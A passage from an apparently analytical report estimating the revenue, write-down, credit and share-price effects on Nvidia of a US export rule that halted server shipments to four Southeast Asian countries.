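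A sales shortfall reduces profit by less than it reduces revenue because Nvidia generally records the cost of chips when it sells them. It expects to keep 71% to 72% of fourth-quarter revenue after production costs and to pay 16% to 18% of its profit in tax. On those figures, a $3.6 billion shortfall would reduce net income by about $2.1 billion if other expenses stayed the same and Nvidia wrote down no chips. That is roughly 9 cents a share, compared with the $2.70 a share Nvidia earned in the third quarter.

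### What the formula takes for granted

The figures in the table are based on Nvidia selling the same amount every day. Sales probably rise during the quarter as Vera Rubin production grows, so the last 67 days may bring in more than 68% of the revenue. If they brought in 72%, each figure would be only about 5% higher.

The choice of start date has a slightly larger effect. Server makers needed licences for many of these orders from 19 November. Counting from that date makes the stop 74 days long and raises every estimate by about 10%. The middle estimate would then be $3.9 billion before resale, equal to the full margin the guidance allows below its midpoint.

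An early restart could change the result far more. If shipments resumed on 1 January and the server makers returned to their normal pace, a 4% share would mean a shortfall of $1.9 billion. If they also worked through the backlog in January, the quarter might show no shortfall.

Nobody outside the companies and the Commerce Department knows how likely that is. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it will require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence tool to help combat smuggling (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia presumably expects to sell to them again, since it is setting conditions for future customers, but the announcement does not replace a licence where the rule requires one.

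Martin reported that Nvidia also plans to implement the remote-access rules worldwide. A neocloud outside the four countries could therefore face new checks and a delay. The formula leaves out sales delayed this way.

### Would anyone else take the chips?

The fraction resold should include only purchases that other customers would not otherwise have made by 31 January. If Microsoft takes chips meant for Johor and cancels an equal delivery due the next week, the resale adds nothing to Nvidia's revenue.

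Most of the evidence suggests that such buyers exist. Kress told investors that every hyperscaler and neocloud Nvidia serves was using all its Nvidia computing capacity, according to 东方财富网. Customers renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper chips, which date from 2022, were paying up to twice the original price. Rental prices for the newer B300 had risen by more than 60% since its launch. Cloud companies had $2.5 trillion of unfilled orders from their own customers, up from $2 trillion three months earlier.

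Kress has an interest in describing demand as strong, but the rental prices would be hard to explain if chips were plentiful. Old hardware normally gets cheaper to rent, so customers who pay double for a four-year-old design probably can't get enough of the new one.

The amounts are also small compared with what Nvidia's biggest customers buy. Hyperscale customers spent about $660 million a day in the third quarter, so the $3.6 billion in the middle estimate is less than six days of their purchases. They can also install equipment quickly. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that they brought Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time they needed for the previous generation. Nvidia can record the sale before the equipment is installed.

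A better reason for doubt is that chips need a site with space and power. Full data centres are evidence of demand for computing, but they have no room for more racks. Nvidia supplies customers with ready sites and funding first, and charges them all on the same terms. Kress also listed data-centre readiness among the considerations behind the fiscal 2028 forecast. If the shortage is now mainly of chips, customers with space will take those freed from the region at once. If it is mainly of buildings and electricity, the freed chips will have to wait with others for a powered site.

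There is probably some of both. Nvidia attributed its higher fiscal 2028 forecast partly to additional supply, which would not have helped if chips had already been plentiful. AI developers have also begun building their own data centres, so the number of possible buyers is growing, though a few weeks' notice is short for any of them.

A finished server is harder to redirect than a chip. A rack designed for liquid cooling cannot go into a hall that has only air cooling, and the new buyer may want different networking, storage or power equipment. The original buyer may have paid a deposit and may object to losing its place, especially if it expects a licence in January. Standard designs are easier to redirect. CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nebius all run Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, so a held rack of that type would suit several buyers with little change. The coverage does not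 identify the models the region's buyers had ordered.

The finished servers matter little to Nvidia's revenue, though, because it has probably already recorded those sales. It needs to redirect the chips it has not yet delivered, and those can go to another server maker's order without dismantling any servers. Assuming that Nvidia resells half of them by the end of January therefore looks cautious. If it resold 80%, the middle estimate would fall to about $0.7 billion, too little to affect how investors judge the quarter.

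Nvidia might be able to sell some of the chips to other buyers in Southeast Asia. The rule exempts data centres owned by American companies, so Nvidia could offer chips intended for a Malaysian-owned cloud company to an American one in Singapore. This would work only if the shipment stop doesn't also cover American-owned buyers, or if Nvidia releases their orders first.

### Delay, redirection and permanent loss

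For example, a Thai-owned cloud company might have an order that would bring Nvidia $100 million of revenue in December. If the company gets its licence in March and still wants the servers, the revenue moves from fiscal 2027 to fiscal 2028. Nvidia reports $100 million less in February and $100 million more later, and the cost is mainly the wait for the money. If the company got its licence in early January and the chips changed hands that month, the delay would not show in the quarterly results.

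If Nvidia instead sells the chips to Oracle in January, fourth-quarter revenue does not change. The Thai company may still buy in March, and Nvidia will then need another set of chips for it. While supply is short, those chips would otherwise have gone to another customer, so who gets them hardly affects Nvidia's total sales, which depend on how many chips it can obtain.

Redirection can also hide a loss until later. If Oracle had planned to buy the same chips in May, Nvidia would have brought that sale forward to January, and it would need another buyer in May to keep its total unchanged. It can find one as long as customers are waiting for chips. If production catches up with demand while the four countries remain closed, the lost sales there will start to reduce Nvidia's revenue.

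Nvidia loses revenue permanently only if demand disappears or moves out of its reach. This is less likely with American tenants than with Chinese ones. An American company that can't rent new capacity in Johor can look for it in Australia, where data-centre companies are working with Nvidia on a planned build-out of up to two gigawatts by 2027. Nvidia sells the chips either way. A Chinese company has fewer alternatives, because the rule's licence requirement aimed at renting applies worldwide. Nvidia would also lose demand from smugglers' customers if enforcement worked.

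Nvidia is less likely to lose buyers to AMD, its main American competitor, than in an ordinary supply interruption, because the rule covers classes of chips regardless of who makes them. A Malaysian cloud company that switched to AMD's most advanced processors would still need a licence. It could instead turn to Chinese suppliers or put off building.

### What refused licences would do to fiscal 2028

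If the Commerce Department refuses most licences, Nvidia would lose more revenue after the fourth quarter than during it. It would lose a full year of sales to locally owned data centres in the region, at a time when it expects to be a much larger company.

Growth of 75% means that Nvidia expects revenue of $175 for every $100 it earns in fiscal 2027. The estimates below assume that this forecast includes normal sales to Southeast Asia, and that Nvidia loses all of them and resells nothing. If those sales are 4% of forecast revenue, the $175 becomes $168, and growth falls to 68%. Growth would be about 73% at a 1% share and 61% at 8%. A 4% loss would more than cancel the increase from 70% to 75% that Kress announced on 17 November.

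The dollar amounts are far larger than those for the quarter. Customers headquartered in the United States and Taiwan alone spent $75.8 billion in the quarter to April 2026. Adding the totals for the next two quarters and the guidance for the fourth gives at least $418 billion for fiscal 2027. Growth of 75% would raise that to at least $731 billion, and a 4% share would be about $29 billion.

That figure is close to a ceiling for the middle share. The rule exempts American-owned data centres, and a loss that large is unlikely because the department would have to refuse nearly every other applicant and all the tenants would have to give up Nvidia's chips instead of renting them in another country. If half of the region's purchases were either exempt or moved elsewhere, the loss would be about $15 billion and growth would be between 71% and 72%. There are no public figures for the share of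 purchases that would be exempt or moved, or for how much of the region's computing Chinese tenants use. A year of refusals would hurt Nvidia mainly through those tenants.

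## Costs from unsold stock and customers' debts

The shipment stop could cost Nvidia more than the lost sales. Nvidia may have to write off chips it can't sell, and customers who borrowed to buy its chips may default on debts that Nvidia has promised to support.

A large write-off looks unlikely, because Nvidia could cut the price of the chips by about 70% before it had to record a loss on them. The credit risk is harder to measure. Nvidia has one known commitment in the region, to the Indonesian company Zankore, and they had not settled its terms by early December.

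### The H20 charge

A company must value its unsold stock at what it cost or what it can be sold for, whichever is lower. If a chip cost Nvidia $8,000 to make and will sell for only $2,000, Nvidia must take a $6,000 charge against profit straight away. The same applies to components it has ordered, no longer needs and can't cancel.

Nvidia took such a charge in 2025 on the H20, a Hopper chip it had weakened to stay within US limits on sales to China. On 9 April the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence to keep selling the H20 there. Six days later Nvidia announced a charge of up to $5.5 billion for stock, purchase commitments and related reserves. The final charge was $1 billion smaller because Nvidia found other uses for some of the materials.

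| Effect of the H20 restriction | Amount |
|---|---|
| Charge first announced | Up to $5.5 billion |
| Charge booked in the quarter to 27 April 2025 | $4.5 billion |
| Sales blocked in that quarter | $2.5 billion |
| Sales lost in the next quarter, by Nvidia's estimate | $8.0 billion |
| Later H20 sales to a customer outside China | $0.65 billion |
| Part of the charge recovered through those sales | $0.18 billion |

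The charge reduced the share of revenue Nvidia kept after production costs from about 71% to 61% in the April quarter. Nvidia also lost about $10.5 billion in sales over two quarters.

Nvidia regained little of the lost business after the US government began granting H20 licences in August 2025. It sold only about $50 million of the chips in the following quarter, as the Chinese government was discouraging companies from buying them. In the July 2026 quarter, Nvidia's Hopper shipments to China were still under $0.9 billion, compared with $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the April 2025 quarter before the restriction took effect.

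### Why the H20 is a poor guide

Nvidia designed the H20 for China. Customers elsewhere could buy stronger Hopper chips, so when Nvidia could no longer sell the H20 in China, it was left with stock that almost nobody else needed. The servers it is now holding back, by contrast, contain chips that it sells worldwide.

Nvidia's chip prices would also have to fall a long way before it needed a write-down. At the margins it forecasts, a chip that sells for $100 costs Nvidia about $28 or $29. Even if it had to sell the chips meant for Johor at half price, it would still make a profit on them.

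The chips in the middle estimate of delayed sales, $3.6 billion before any resale, cost about $1.0 billion to produce. The charge would equal that full amount if all those chips became worthless. Kress told investors on 17 November that Nvidia was still studying the new controls and that demand far exceeded supply. A charge near $1 billion is very hard to reconcile with those statements.

The comparison with the H20 would be more apt if the stop lasted longer, because Nvidia is moving customers to Vera Rubin and chips from the previous generation will be less attractive by the summer. A delay of a few weeks would probably require no charge, but a year's delay might force Nvidia to discount older chips. Finished machines are mainly a problem for the server makers that own them.

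### $390 billion of orders to suppliers

Nvidia has to order memory, components and manufacturing capacity long before it sells a chip. Its supply commitments, which it must pay for whether or not it sells the finished products, have risen 40%, from $279 billion to $390 billion. This makes Nvidia more vulnerable to any fall in demand than it was in April 2025.

Nvidia's growth forecast implies sales of $731 billion in fiscal 2028, which would cost about $208 billion to produce at today's margins. At that rate, the $390 billion of commitments would cover nearly two years of production. This assumes that the commitments are all for ordinary production costs, but some may be for capacity that Nvidia will use over a longer period.

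Southeast Asia accounts for a small share of the commitments. Even if the US government refused nearly every licence for a year and Nvidia lost $29 billion of sales, those chips would cost about $8 billion to produce, or 2% of the commitments. The memory and wafers are also the same for a server in Johor as for one in Texas, so Nvidia can redirect them before the chips are finished.

The lost sales would be dangerous if demand also weakened elsewhere. If Nvidia needed 5% less than it had ordered, the surplus would be almost $20 billion. Nvidia could then no longer count on American customers to buy what Southeast Asia didn't, and the stop would add to an existing surplus.

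### Borrowing against chips

The cost of customers' debts depends on how neoclouds pay for their servers. Suppose a Malaysian neocloud wants $100 million of servers and has a tenant willing to rent them for five years. It might put in $25 million of its own money and borrow $75 million. The lender takes a claim on the servers and on the tenant's payments. If the neocloud stops repaying the loan, the lender can sell the servers or find another tenant.

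A licence requirement can disrupt this arrangement before the neocloud has borrowed anything. Lenders may now insist on seeing a US licence before they release money for chips, Manoj Purush of the law firm Reed Smith told Reuters (*New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny*, AsiaOne, 2026). Two other people told Reuters that lenders may lean towards cancelling a signed loan if the borrower can't get a licence and hasn't yet drawn the money.

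The lender loses little in that case, but the neocloud may still have to pay for the electricity it has reserved and the building work it has ordered. Nvidia loses the order or waits longer for it. A neocloud that gets its licence in January may need several more weeks to persuade its banks, so the licence date is only the earliest date sales could resume.

The lender has more to lose once the servers are running. If the tenant is Chinese and the neocloud doesn't get its licence by the February deadline, the neocloud may have to end the service while it still owes most of the $75 million. Repaying the full loan over five years takes $15 million a year before interest, and a replacement tenant may not pay enough to cover that.

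The machines may not be easy to sell either. The November rule covers transfers within a country, so a lender that seized servers in Johor might need a licence to sell them even to a locally owned company nearby.

### The loans that have stalled

Bloomberg reported on 25 November that, within days of the rule, banks and funds had slowed or paused financing for data centres serving ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Faisal's *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (2026), a summary of that report, says that the four named loans total $7.8 billion and that nobody had reported a cancellation. 中财网's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026), a Chinese account of the same events, gives the status of each loan.

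| Borrower | Loan | Reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres | $6.6 billion | Due diligence postponed |
| Aolani | $480 million | Extra questions from banks |
| Digital Halo | $372 million | One bank has dropped out |
| A data centre in Thailand | $300 million | A private credit fund has withdrawn |

Aolani is a Singapore neocloud whose $480 million loan is tied to ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. "Frozen" may be too strong for this loan, since 中财网 reports only that the banks are asking more questions. Its account doesn't name the lenders or give the loan's purpose, though neoclouds mostly borrow to buy servers. If Aolani spent the full amount on Nvidia chips within one quarter, the purchase would be less than 0.4% of the revenue Nvidia forecasts for the fourth quarter.

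Bridge, a data-centre operator owned by the investment firm Bain Capital, accounts for 85% of the $7.8 billion. Such operators usually borrow for buildings, power and cooling, while their tenants supply the servers. A delay to Bridge's loan could therefore hold back chip sales by leaving neoclouds without a site, but the loan's value is a poor measure of the sales at risk.

The caution extends beyond the four countries. According to AsiaOne, lenders are asking whether PaleBlueDot, a Californian neocloud seeking about $600 million, needs a licence for a South Korean site intended for the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu.

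Sources disagree on how much of the region's data-centre lending depends on Chinese companies. Garcia Herrero (2026) writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that Chinese firms dominate the region's rental market for computing power. But the French bank Natixis found only $3.6 billion of loans to projects with Chinese owners and tenants, out of $48 billion in syndicated data-centre loans in Southeast Asia since 2023, according to AsiaOne. The $3.6 billion may include only loans from Chinese and Southeast Asian banks. It could also exclude deals still under negotiation in November, which would explain why the Bridge loan alone is larger.

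Data-centre borrowers across Asia Pacific had raised $36.9 billion in 2026 by 2 December, 45% more than in 2025, according to figures from the data company Dealogic in the same article. Nearly all of that lending came before the rule, so it is better evidence of how much money was available then than of what banks will do next.

### Thousands of B300s for sale

A lender's protection depends on what it could get for the chips. Three people told CNBC that sellers have been offering an unusually large number since the rule took effect, including thousands of B300s. Stan's *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (2026), which summarises CNBC's report, says two of the three attributed the surge directly to the rule, including Jack Duhamel, president of the AI hardware marketplace GPU Mart. The two people other than Duhamel said the chips had been meant for data centres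 that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

Resale of thousands of chips is unlikely to take many customers away from Nvidia. At an assumed price of $50,000 each, 5,000 B300s would be worth $250 million, or about five hours of the company's data-centre revenue in the third quarter.

Lenders have more reason to worry, because they would be selling in the same second-hand market at the same time as everyone else. In the example above, a 30% fall in resale prices would cut the servers' value from $100 million to $70 million, less than the $75 million loan. If the lender had expected such a fall, it would probably have required the neocloud to put in more of its own money, and it may do so on the next loan.

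The listings are offers, and the same chips can appear in several brokers' offers, so they don't show how far prices have fallen. Rental prices are a better sign of what lenders can expect. Stan's *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (2026) reports that Asian data centres are trying to rent capacity to American customers and that B300 rents have fallen, though from a high level.

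The rule is probably not the only cause. AI developers have also been reselling rented capacity they had overcommitted to, and prices on some long-term rentals have fallen sharply, according to Faisal's *Banks Balk at $3.1 Billion Nvidia-Backed AI Chip Loan as Syndication Stalls* (2026). If that continues, it would be less safe to assume that other buyers will quickly take the chips Nvidia can't send to Southeast Asia. The listings alone are weak evidence against that assumption, because chips listed in Asia may still sell in America.

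### What Nvidia has promised to pay

Nvidia helps some customers borrow. It may guarantee their debts, promising to pay if they don't. AsiaOne also lists commitments to rent computing power and residual-value support, in which Nvidia accepts some of the risk that used chips will be worth less than expected. A fall in B300 prices could directly cost Nvidia money on any chips whose resale value it has promised to support.

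The largest published figure is Nvidia's $118 billion of guarantees. Nvidia had paid nothing under them by 25 October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). The total is a maximum that Nvidia would reach only gradually, as builders complete the projects. Up to $105 billion of it relates to data-centre construction for OpenAI, centred on a campus in Ohio. The other guarantees total about $13 billion, so even if all of them were in Southeast Asia, the regional exposure could not be much above that.

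Nvidia has also committed $102 billion to renting data centres and cloud computing capacity. It would owe this money even if it had no use for either. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* gives another total, which may overlap with both of these, so adding the figures could count some commitments twice.

Nvidia has not broken down the $118 billion or the $102 billion by region, and neither total measures what it could lose in Southeast Asia. Its overdue quarterly report should contain more detailed notes on its guarantees.

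Some of these promises depend on conditions that a stalled project would not meet. Kress said the OpenAI guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). If Nvidia sets similar conditions for neoclouds in Southeast Asia, it would lose the sale when a company can't get a licence, but it would owe nothing under the guarantee.

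### Zankore

The only commitment known to concern the region is to Zankore, a neocloud that Nvidia is developing in Indonesia with Nokia and the local telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison. Dina's *Nvidia-backed Zankore raises a $3.1bn loan to buy Nvidia GPUs for Indonesia* (2026) reports that in September Zankore arranged a loan of up to $3.1 billion from Citi, ING, Natixis, QNB and UOB to deploy Nvidia chips. Nvidia agreed to buy any computing capacity Zankore can't sell, up to 100 megawatts, for six years. But Hindustan Times' *$3.1 billion AI chip loan backed by Nvidia stalls amid scrutiny* (2026) reports that the two sides have not finalised the terms.

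The five banks have been unable to sell parts of the loan to other lenders, and Zankore has not drawn any of the money. The delay began before the November rule, as the banks had already missed their target of finishing by the end of October. Faisal lists two obstacles besides the rule: lenders aren't satisfied with the terms of Nvidia's promise, and Zankore hasn't approved the financial model that the lenders' credit committees need.

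The rule has added a third risk. Although Zankore's customers are all American, according to Faisal, it needs a licence because it is an Indonesian buyer. Its lenders are considering what would happen if the US government delayed, refused or later withdrew that licence.

After a refusal, Nvidia would lose an order but probably wouldn't have to pay anything, because Zankore would have no chips and so no unsold capacity for Nvidia to buy. A withdrawal after the chips were running would be worse, because if American customers left as a result, Nvidia could have to pay for capacity that nobody else wanted. That would depend on what the final contract says about changes in the law.

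The loan gives a rough idea of the amount. Repaying $3.1 billion over its five-year term would take $620 million a year before interest, and lenders would presumably want Nvidia's promise to cover at least that. Nvidia could easily afford it, having earned $64.9 billion in the third quarter, or about $710 million a day.

The stalled loans may also lead Nvidia to take on more of this risk. If banks will no longer lend to a neocloud in Jakarta or Johor based on its tenants and its chips, Nvidia can offer a larger guarantee to win the sale. It would report the revenue on delivery but remain exposed to the customer's debts for years.

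## How Nvidia's shares moved and what analysts said

Nvidia's share price reacted little, if at all, to the Financial Times report of the shipment stop. On 27 November, the first trading session after the report, the shares were about two percentage points behind the Nasdaq around midday. By the close on 1 December, the gap was about half a point. Nvidia's biggest swings that month, a 14% fall on 20 November and a 31% rise on the next trading day, coincided with news about its accounts and its chief executive.

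### Prices from 13 November to 1 December

The table compares Nvidia's share price with the Nasdaq Composite, an index of nearly all the shares listed on the Nasdaq exchange. US markets were closed on 26 November for Thanksgiving and opened for a short session on the 27th, so the first full day of trading after the report was 30 November.

| Trading days | Nvidia's last close | Nvidia's change | Nasdaq Composite | Difference in points |
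|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 November | about $162 | −2% | −0.9% | −1 |
| 16 to 19 November | $145.98 | about −10% | −5.0% | −5 |
| 20 November | about $126 | −14.0% | −5.3% | −9 |
| 23 November | about $165 | +31.5% | +6.5% | +25 |
| 24 to 27 November | about $148 | about −10% | +0.2% | −10 |
| 30 November | about $150 | +1.4% | +1.5% | 0 |
| 1 December | $154.57 | +2.8% | +1.3% | +1.5 |

EconoTimes reported two of these closing prices, in *Nvidia Ends at $145.98 as Shares Hit a Fresh 52-Week Low* (2026) and *NVIDIA Ends at $154.57 With Volume at 0.21 Times Five-Day Average* (2026). The prices marked "about" are calculations. Most of them apply reported daily changes to one of those two closes and should be right to within a dollar or so. The price for 13 November is less precise because it is based on the previous day's low of $148.80, when the shares were down nearly 14%.

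The Nasdaq 100, which tracks the exchange's largest non-financial companies, moved much like the Composite. It rose 1.27% on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Nasdaq-100 Ends November Down More Than 4%, About 13% Below October Peak* (2026), and 1.7% on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Gains 2.8% as U.S. Stocks Extend Rally* (2026). Chip shares moved more sharply. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, their usual benchmark, fell 10.7% on 20 November and rose 14% on 23 November.

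Nvidia's shares fell 47.5% between their record close on 6 October and 20 November, while the Nasdaq fell 17.9%, as Bomey reported in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (2026). About two-thirds of Nvidia's decline had happened by 13 November, the last trading day before the Commerce Department released the November rule.

### Huang, the results and the accounts

Nvidia's shares fell nearly 14% on the morning of 12 November but closed only 4.3% lower, according to Kiplinger. That recovery is a good reason not to read much into the stock's early moves on other days.

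The November rule came out on Monday the 16th. The Nasdaq Composite fell 626 points, or 2.5%, that day, according to the headline of Dittman's *Nasdaq Falls 626 Points to Start Nvidia-Anthropic Week* (2026). Investors also had other concerns, including Nvidia's first results without Huang and the flotation of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, both due that week. The market fell again on Tuesday, and Venema's *Dow Dives 848 Points as NSA Outage Wrecks Tech* (2026) linked that drop to reports that a national security communications network was down.

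By the time Nvidia published its results after the close on Tuesday, its shares had fallen about 24% since the end of October. They were down 17% for the year, according to *Nvidia delivers strong results as investors weigh post-Huang future* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. The data site StatMuse gives a 2025 closing price of $186.49, so the shares must have closed at about $155.

Nvidia's shares rose nearly 4% in after-hours trading on 17 November. Investors already knew about the rule, which the Reuters story mentions, but still paid more for the shares after seeing the company's sales forecast. The gain disappeared almost at once. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026) counted 20 November as Nvidia's sixth losing session in a row, so the shares also fell on the 18th, although the Nasdaq rose that day. They closed on the 19th, the day the rule took effect,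 about 9% below their after-hours level on the 17th.

Nvidia's shares fell 14% the next day, after reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission was examining the company's accounting. The fall was also part of a much wider sell-off. Investors were worried about the borrowing behind AI investment and thought a rise in US interest rates in December was nearly certain.

Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on Monday the 23rd, and the shares had their best day since 2003. The company gained $954 billion in market value, a record for any US company, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Soars 1,471 Points as Huang Returns to Nvidia*. Nikkei Asia reported the same day that suppliers were suspending shipments to Southeast Asia, but the gain was so large that even a $50 billion loss from that news would not have been visible in the share price.

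More news followed on 1 December, when Huang appeared at a closed hearing in the House of Representatives and the news site Semafor reported that President Trump had privately discussed the government taking a stake in Nvidia. *뉴욕증시, 반도체주 강세에 3일째 상승⋯나스닥 1.31% ↑* (정, 2026) gave the stake report as one reason for that day's gain. The technology rally paused on 2 December, according to dpa-AFX's *Aktien New York Schluss* (2026).

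Huang's Senate hearing followed on 3 December, and Nvidia missed the deadline for its quarterly report the next day. Inquisitr reported a 7.8% fall in the shares alongside news of the delay, a loss of close to $300 billion at a value of $3.8 trillion. Investors' reaction to the shipment stop would be almost impossible to isolate from a price move in those two days. The hearing dealt directly with chips shipped to Southeast Asia, but Huang also answered questions about his conduct and smuggling to China, and the quarterly report was overdue as well.

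### How to isolate one piece of news

The standard way to estimate a news story's effect on a share price is to subtract the market's move from the share's move over the same period. If Nvidia falls 3% on a day when the Nasdaq falls 2%, the story can account for at most about one percentage point of the fall, and only if nothing else affected Nvidia that day.

Nvidia fell 14.0% on 20 November. The Nasdaq 100 fell 5.6% and the Philadelphia chip index 10.7%, according to 이 (2026), in *뉴욕증시, 나스닥 5.3% 폭락...기술주 매도세 극심*. Measured against the Nasdaq 100, Nvidia's own bad news accounted for 8.4 points of its fall, or almost $300 billion, compared with 3.3 points, or about $115 billion, when measured against the chip index. The lower figure is probably more accurate, because AMD fell 13.3% and Broadcom 12.2% on the same day without any news about the SEC and their accounts.

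Nvidia also makes up a large part of these indexes. The Straits Times' *US stocks rebound as Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq 100 gained more than $2 trillion on 23 November. Nvidia's $954 billion gain was nearly half of that. Subtracting the index's move from Nvidia's on such a day removes some of the effect being measured. This matters much less when Nvidia moves by 1% or 2%.

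A further adjustment accounts for Nvidia's tendency to rise and fall more than the market. If, for illustration, Nvidia normally moves 1.5% for every 1% move in the Nasdaq, it would be expected to rise 3% on a day when the Nasdaq rises 2%. A gain of only 2% would then be one percentage point short. In a rising market, this adjustment makes the effect of bad news look larger than simply subtracting the Nasdaq's gain from Nvidia's move does.

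None of these methods can separate the effects of two pieces of Nvidia news that arrive together. Between 16 and 19 November, Nvidia's shares fell about five percentage points more than the Nasdaq, a difference worth nearly $200 billion. The November rule came out and took effect in those four days, so part of the fall may well be due to it. But Nvidia also reported its results in those days, and there was continuing doubt about who would run the company. On the 16th, three people told Reuters that the board was not considering Huang's return.

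### How much of the report was new

By the evening of 25 November, investors who followed the subject closely knew most of the story from the rule, Nikkei Asia's report of suspended shipments and Bloomberg's report of stalled loans.

The Financial Times also reported Nvidia's part in the decision and named the four countries. The possibility that the stop also covered American-owned buyers, whom the rule exempts, was the useful part for anyone estimating Nvidia's revenue. Confirmation that server makers were holding the orders that did need a licence should not have changed forecasts.

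If exempt orders made up half of the region's purchases and the stop covered them, the report would have added about $1.8 billion to the delayed sales that investors should already have expected.

Old news can still move a share price when a larger newspaper reports it, and many investors had probably not read Nikkei Asia. Some may have taken Nvidia's involvement as a sign that its lawyers were more worried than the company had said. That would be a reason to sell even if few servers turned out to be delayed.

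### The ten per cent fall before the report

Nvidia's shares fell about 10% between 23 and 27 November, while the Nasdaq was flat. Someone looking only at the week's change could easily blame the Financial Times for the fall.

Nearly all of the fall in Nvidia's shares came before The Straits Times carried the story at 2:08pm in Singapore on 26 November. It was then 1:08am in New York on a public holiday, and the shares had last traded the previous afternoon. They were down 7% on the morning of the 25th, according to ABC News' *Stocks tumble as tech sell-off resumes; Nvidia falls 7%* (2026), and almost unchanged shortly after noon on the 27th, with less than an hour of trading left. Unless they moved sharply in that last hour, they must have closed at about $148 on the 25th.

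The timing of the fall is more certain than its size, which is calculated from the reported close for 1 December. If that figure is right, Nvidia lost about two-fifths of Monday's gain in two days. Part of the fall would be expected after a record jump. Dittman, in *Stocks Rally Off Lows Despite Inflation and AI Gloom* (2026), described the main indexes as recovering from deep losses on the 25th while technology shares remained weak.

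Part of the fall could have been an early reaction to the stop, since Nikkei Asia's report was already out and Bloomberg's story about the loans appeared on the 25th. But the stop can't have been the main cause if investors were being at all careful. A 10% fall from Monday's close is about $400 billion. If Nvidia lost the four countries permanently and resold nothing, it would lose 4% of its revenue, and 4% of its value was about $160 billion. Even the high estimate of 8% would justify a fall of only about $320 billion.

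### The first three sessions after it

Nvidia's shares opened weakly on 27 November and were down nearly 3% at one point. Shortly after noon they were up 0.12%, while the Nasdaq was up 2%, according to EconoTimes' *Nasdaq Gains 2% as AI and Chip Shares Rebound at Midday* (2026). The gap of 1.9 percentage points between Nvidia and the Nasdaq was worth about $68 billion in Nvidia's market value.

On 30 November Nvidia again fell early, by more than 2%, and again recovered. It closed 1.37% higher, nearly matching the Nasdaq Composite's 1.45% gain, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026). On 1 December it beat the index by 1.5 percentage points.

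Over the three sessions combined, Nvidia trailed the Nasdaq by about half a percentage point, or roughly $20 billion of market value. After adjusting for Nvidia's larger swings relative to the index, the shortfall is nearer three points, or a little over $100 billion. Both figures use midday prices for 27 November. Neither is clearly different from zero in a month when Nvidia also fell 9.2% in one day, on 5 November.

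Nvidia's shares lagged those of several other chip companies. Micron and SK Hynix, which make memory chips, each gained more than 6% on 30 November. AMD rose 8.4% and Broadcom 5.4% the next day, when Nvidia rose less than 3%. AMD also needs licences for its advanced chips under the November rule, so general fear of the rule should have held its shares back too. Something specific to Nvidia was probably keeping buyers away. The shipment stop is one possible reason, but the SEC's questions and the hearings in Congress seem at least as likely.

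### Why a 1% fall can cost more than the lost sales

Nvidia was worth roughly $3.8 trillion on 17 November, so a 1% fall in its shares would reduce its market value by about $38 billion. That is more than ten times the middle estimate of fourth-quarter sales held up by the stop ($3.6 billion before any resale) and about 18 times the profit on those sales ($2.1 billion).

That would not make the fall irrational, because a share is a claim on all of a company's future profits, while the estimate of lost sales covers only 67 days. How far the shares should reasonably fall depends almost entirely on how long investors expect the problem to last.

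If Nvidia lost the profit on $3.6 billion of sales and business then returned to normal, each share would be worth about 9 cents less, or 0.06% of a $155 price. If the four countries were closed permanently and no other buyers took the chips, Nvidia would be worth about 4% less, or roughly $6 a share. This assumes that sales to the region are as profitable as the rest and would have grown at the same rate.

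Most expectations lie between 9 cents and $6. A fall of 1%, for example, would make sense if investors saw a one-in-four chance of the permanent loss, or if they were certain of losing a quarter of the region's business. The share price alone doesn't show which they believe.

If Nvidia's caution makes investors think the Commerce Secretary will add India or the Gulf states to the rule's list, they may also lower their forecasts for sales there, which the Financial Times did not mention. They could also worry about fines for past shipments, which would cost Nvidia money without reducing its revenue.

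Nvidia could lose $3.6 billion of sales for the quarter and its shares could still rise, because investors had expected worse or because other news pleased them. A steady share price therefore doesn't prove that the stop costs Nvidia nothing. The talk on 1 December of a government stake may have pleased investors in this way. A government that owned part of Nvidia would have a financial interest in granting it licences, though there is no sign that investors considered this.

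### March 2025 and October 2023

Nvidia's shares fell about 9% on 3 March 2025, a loss of roughly $265 billion in market value. That day K. Shanmugam, Singapore's home affairs and law minister, said that servers Dell and Supermicro had supplied to companies in Singapore had gone on to Malaysia and might contain Nvidia chips. A few days before, Singapore had charged three men with fraud in a case involving transactions worth about $390 million.

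This fall is an unreliable precedent for how Nvidia's shares react to news about diverted servers, because President Trump confirmed on the same day that 25% tariffs on Canada and Mexico would start the next morning. The Nasdaq fell 2.6%, about six percentage points less than Nvidia. The Singapore news can't explain all of that gap, because manufacturers build many of Nvidia's servers in Mexico, so the tariffs threatened Nvidia more than the average company.

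A clearer case came on 31 October 2023, when the Wall Street Journal reported that new US export rules could force Nvidia to cancel up to $5 billion of orders from Chinese companies for the following year. The shares fell nearly 5% in early trading, closed about 1% lower and more than recovered the next day. Nvidia was worth about $1 trillion then, so the loss at the close was around $10 billion, twice the value of the orders.

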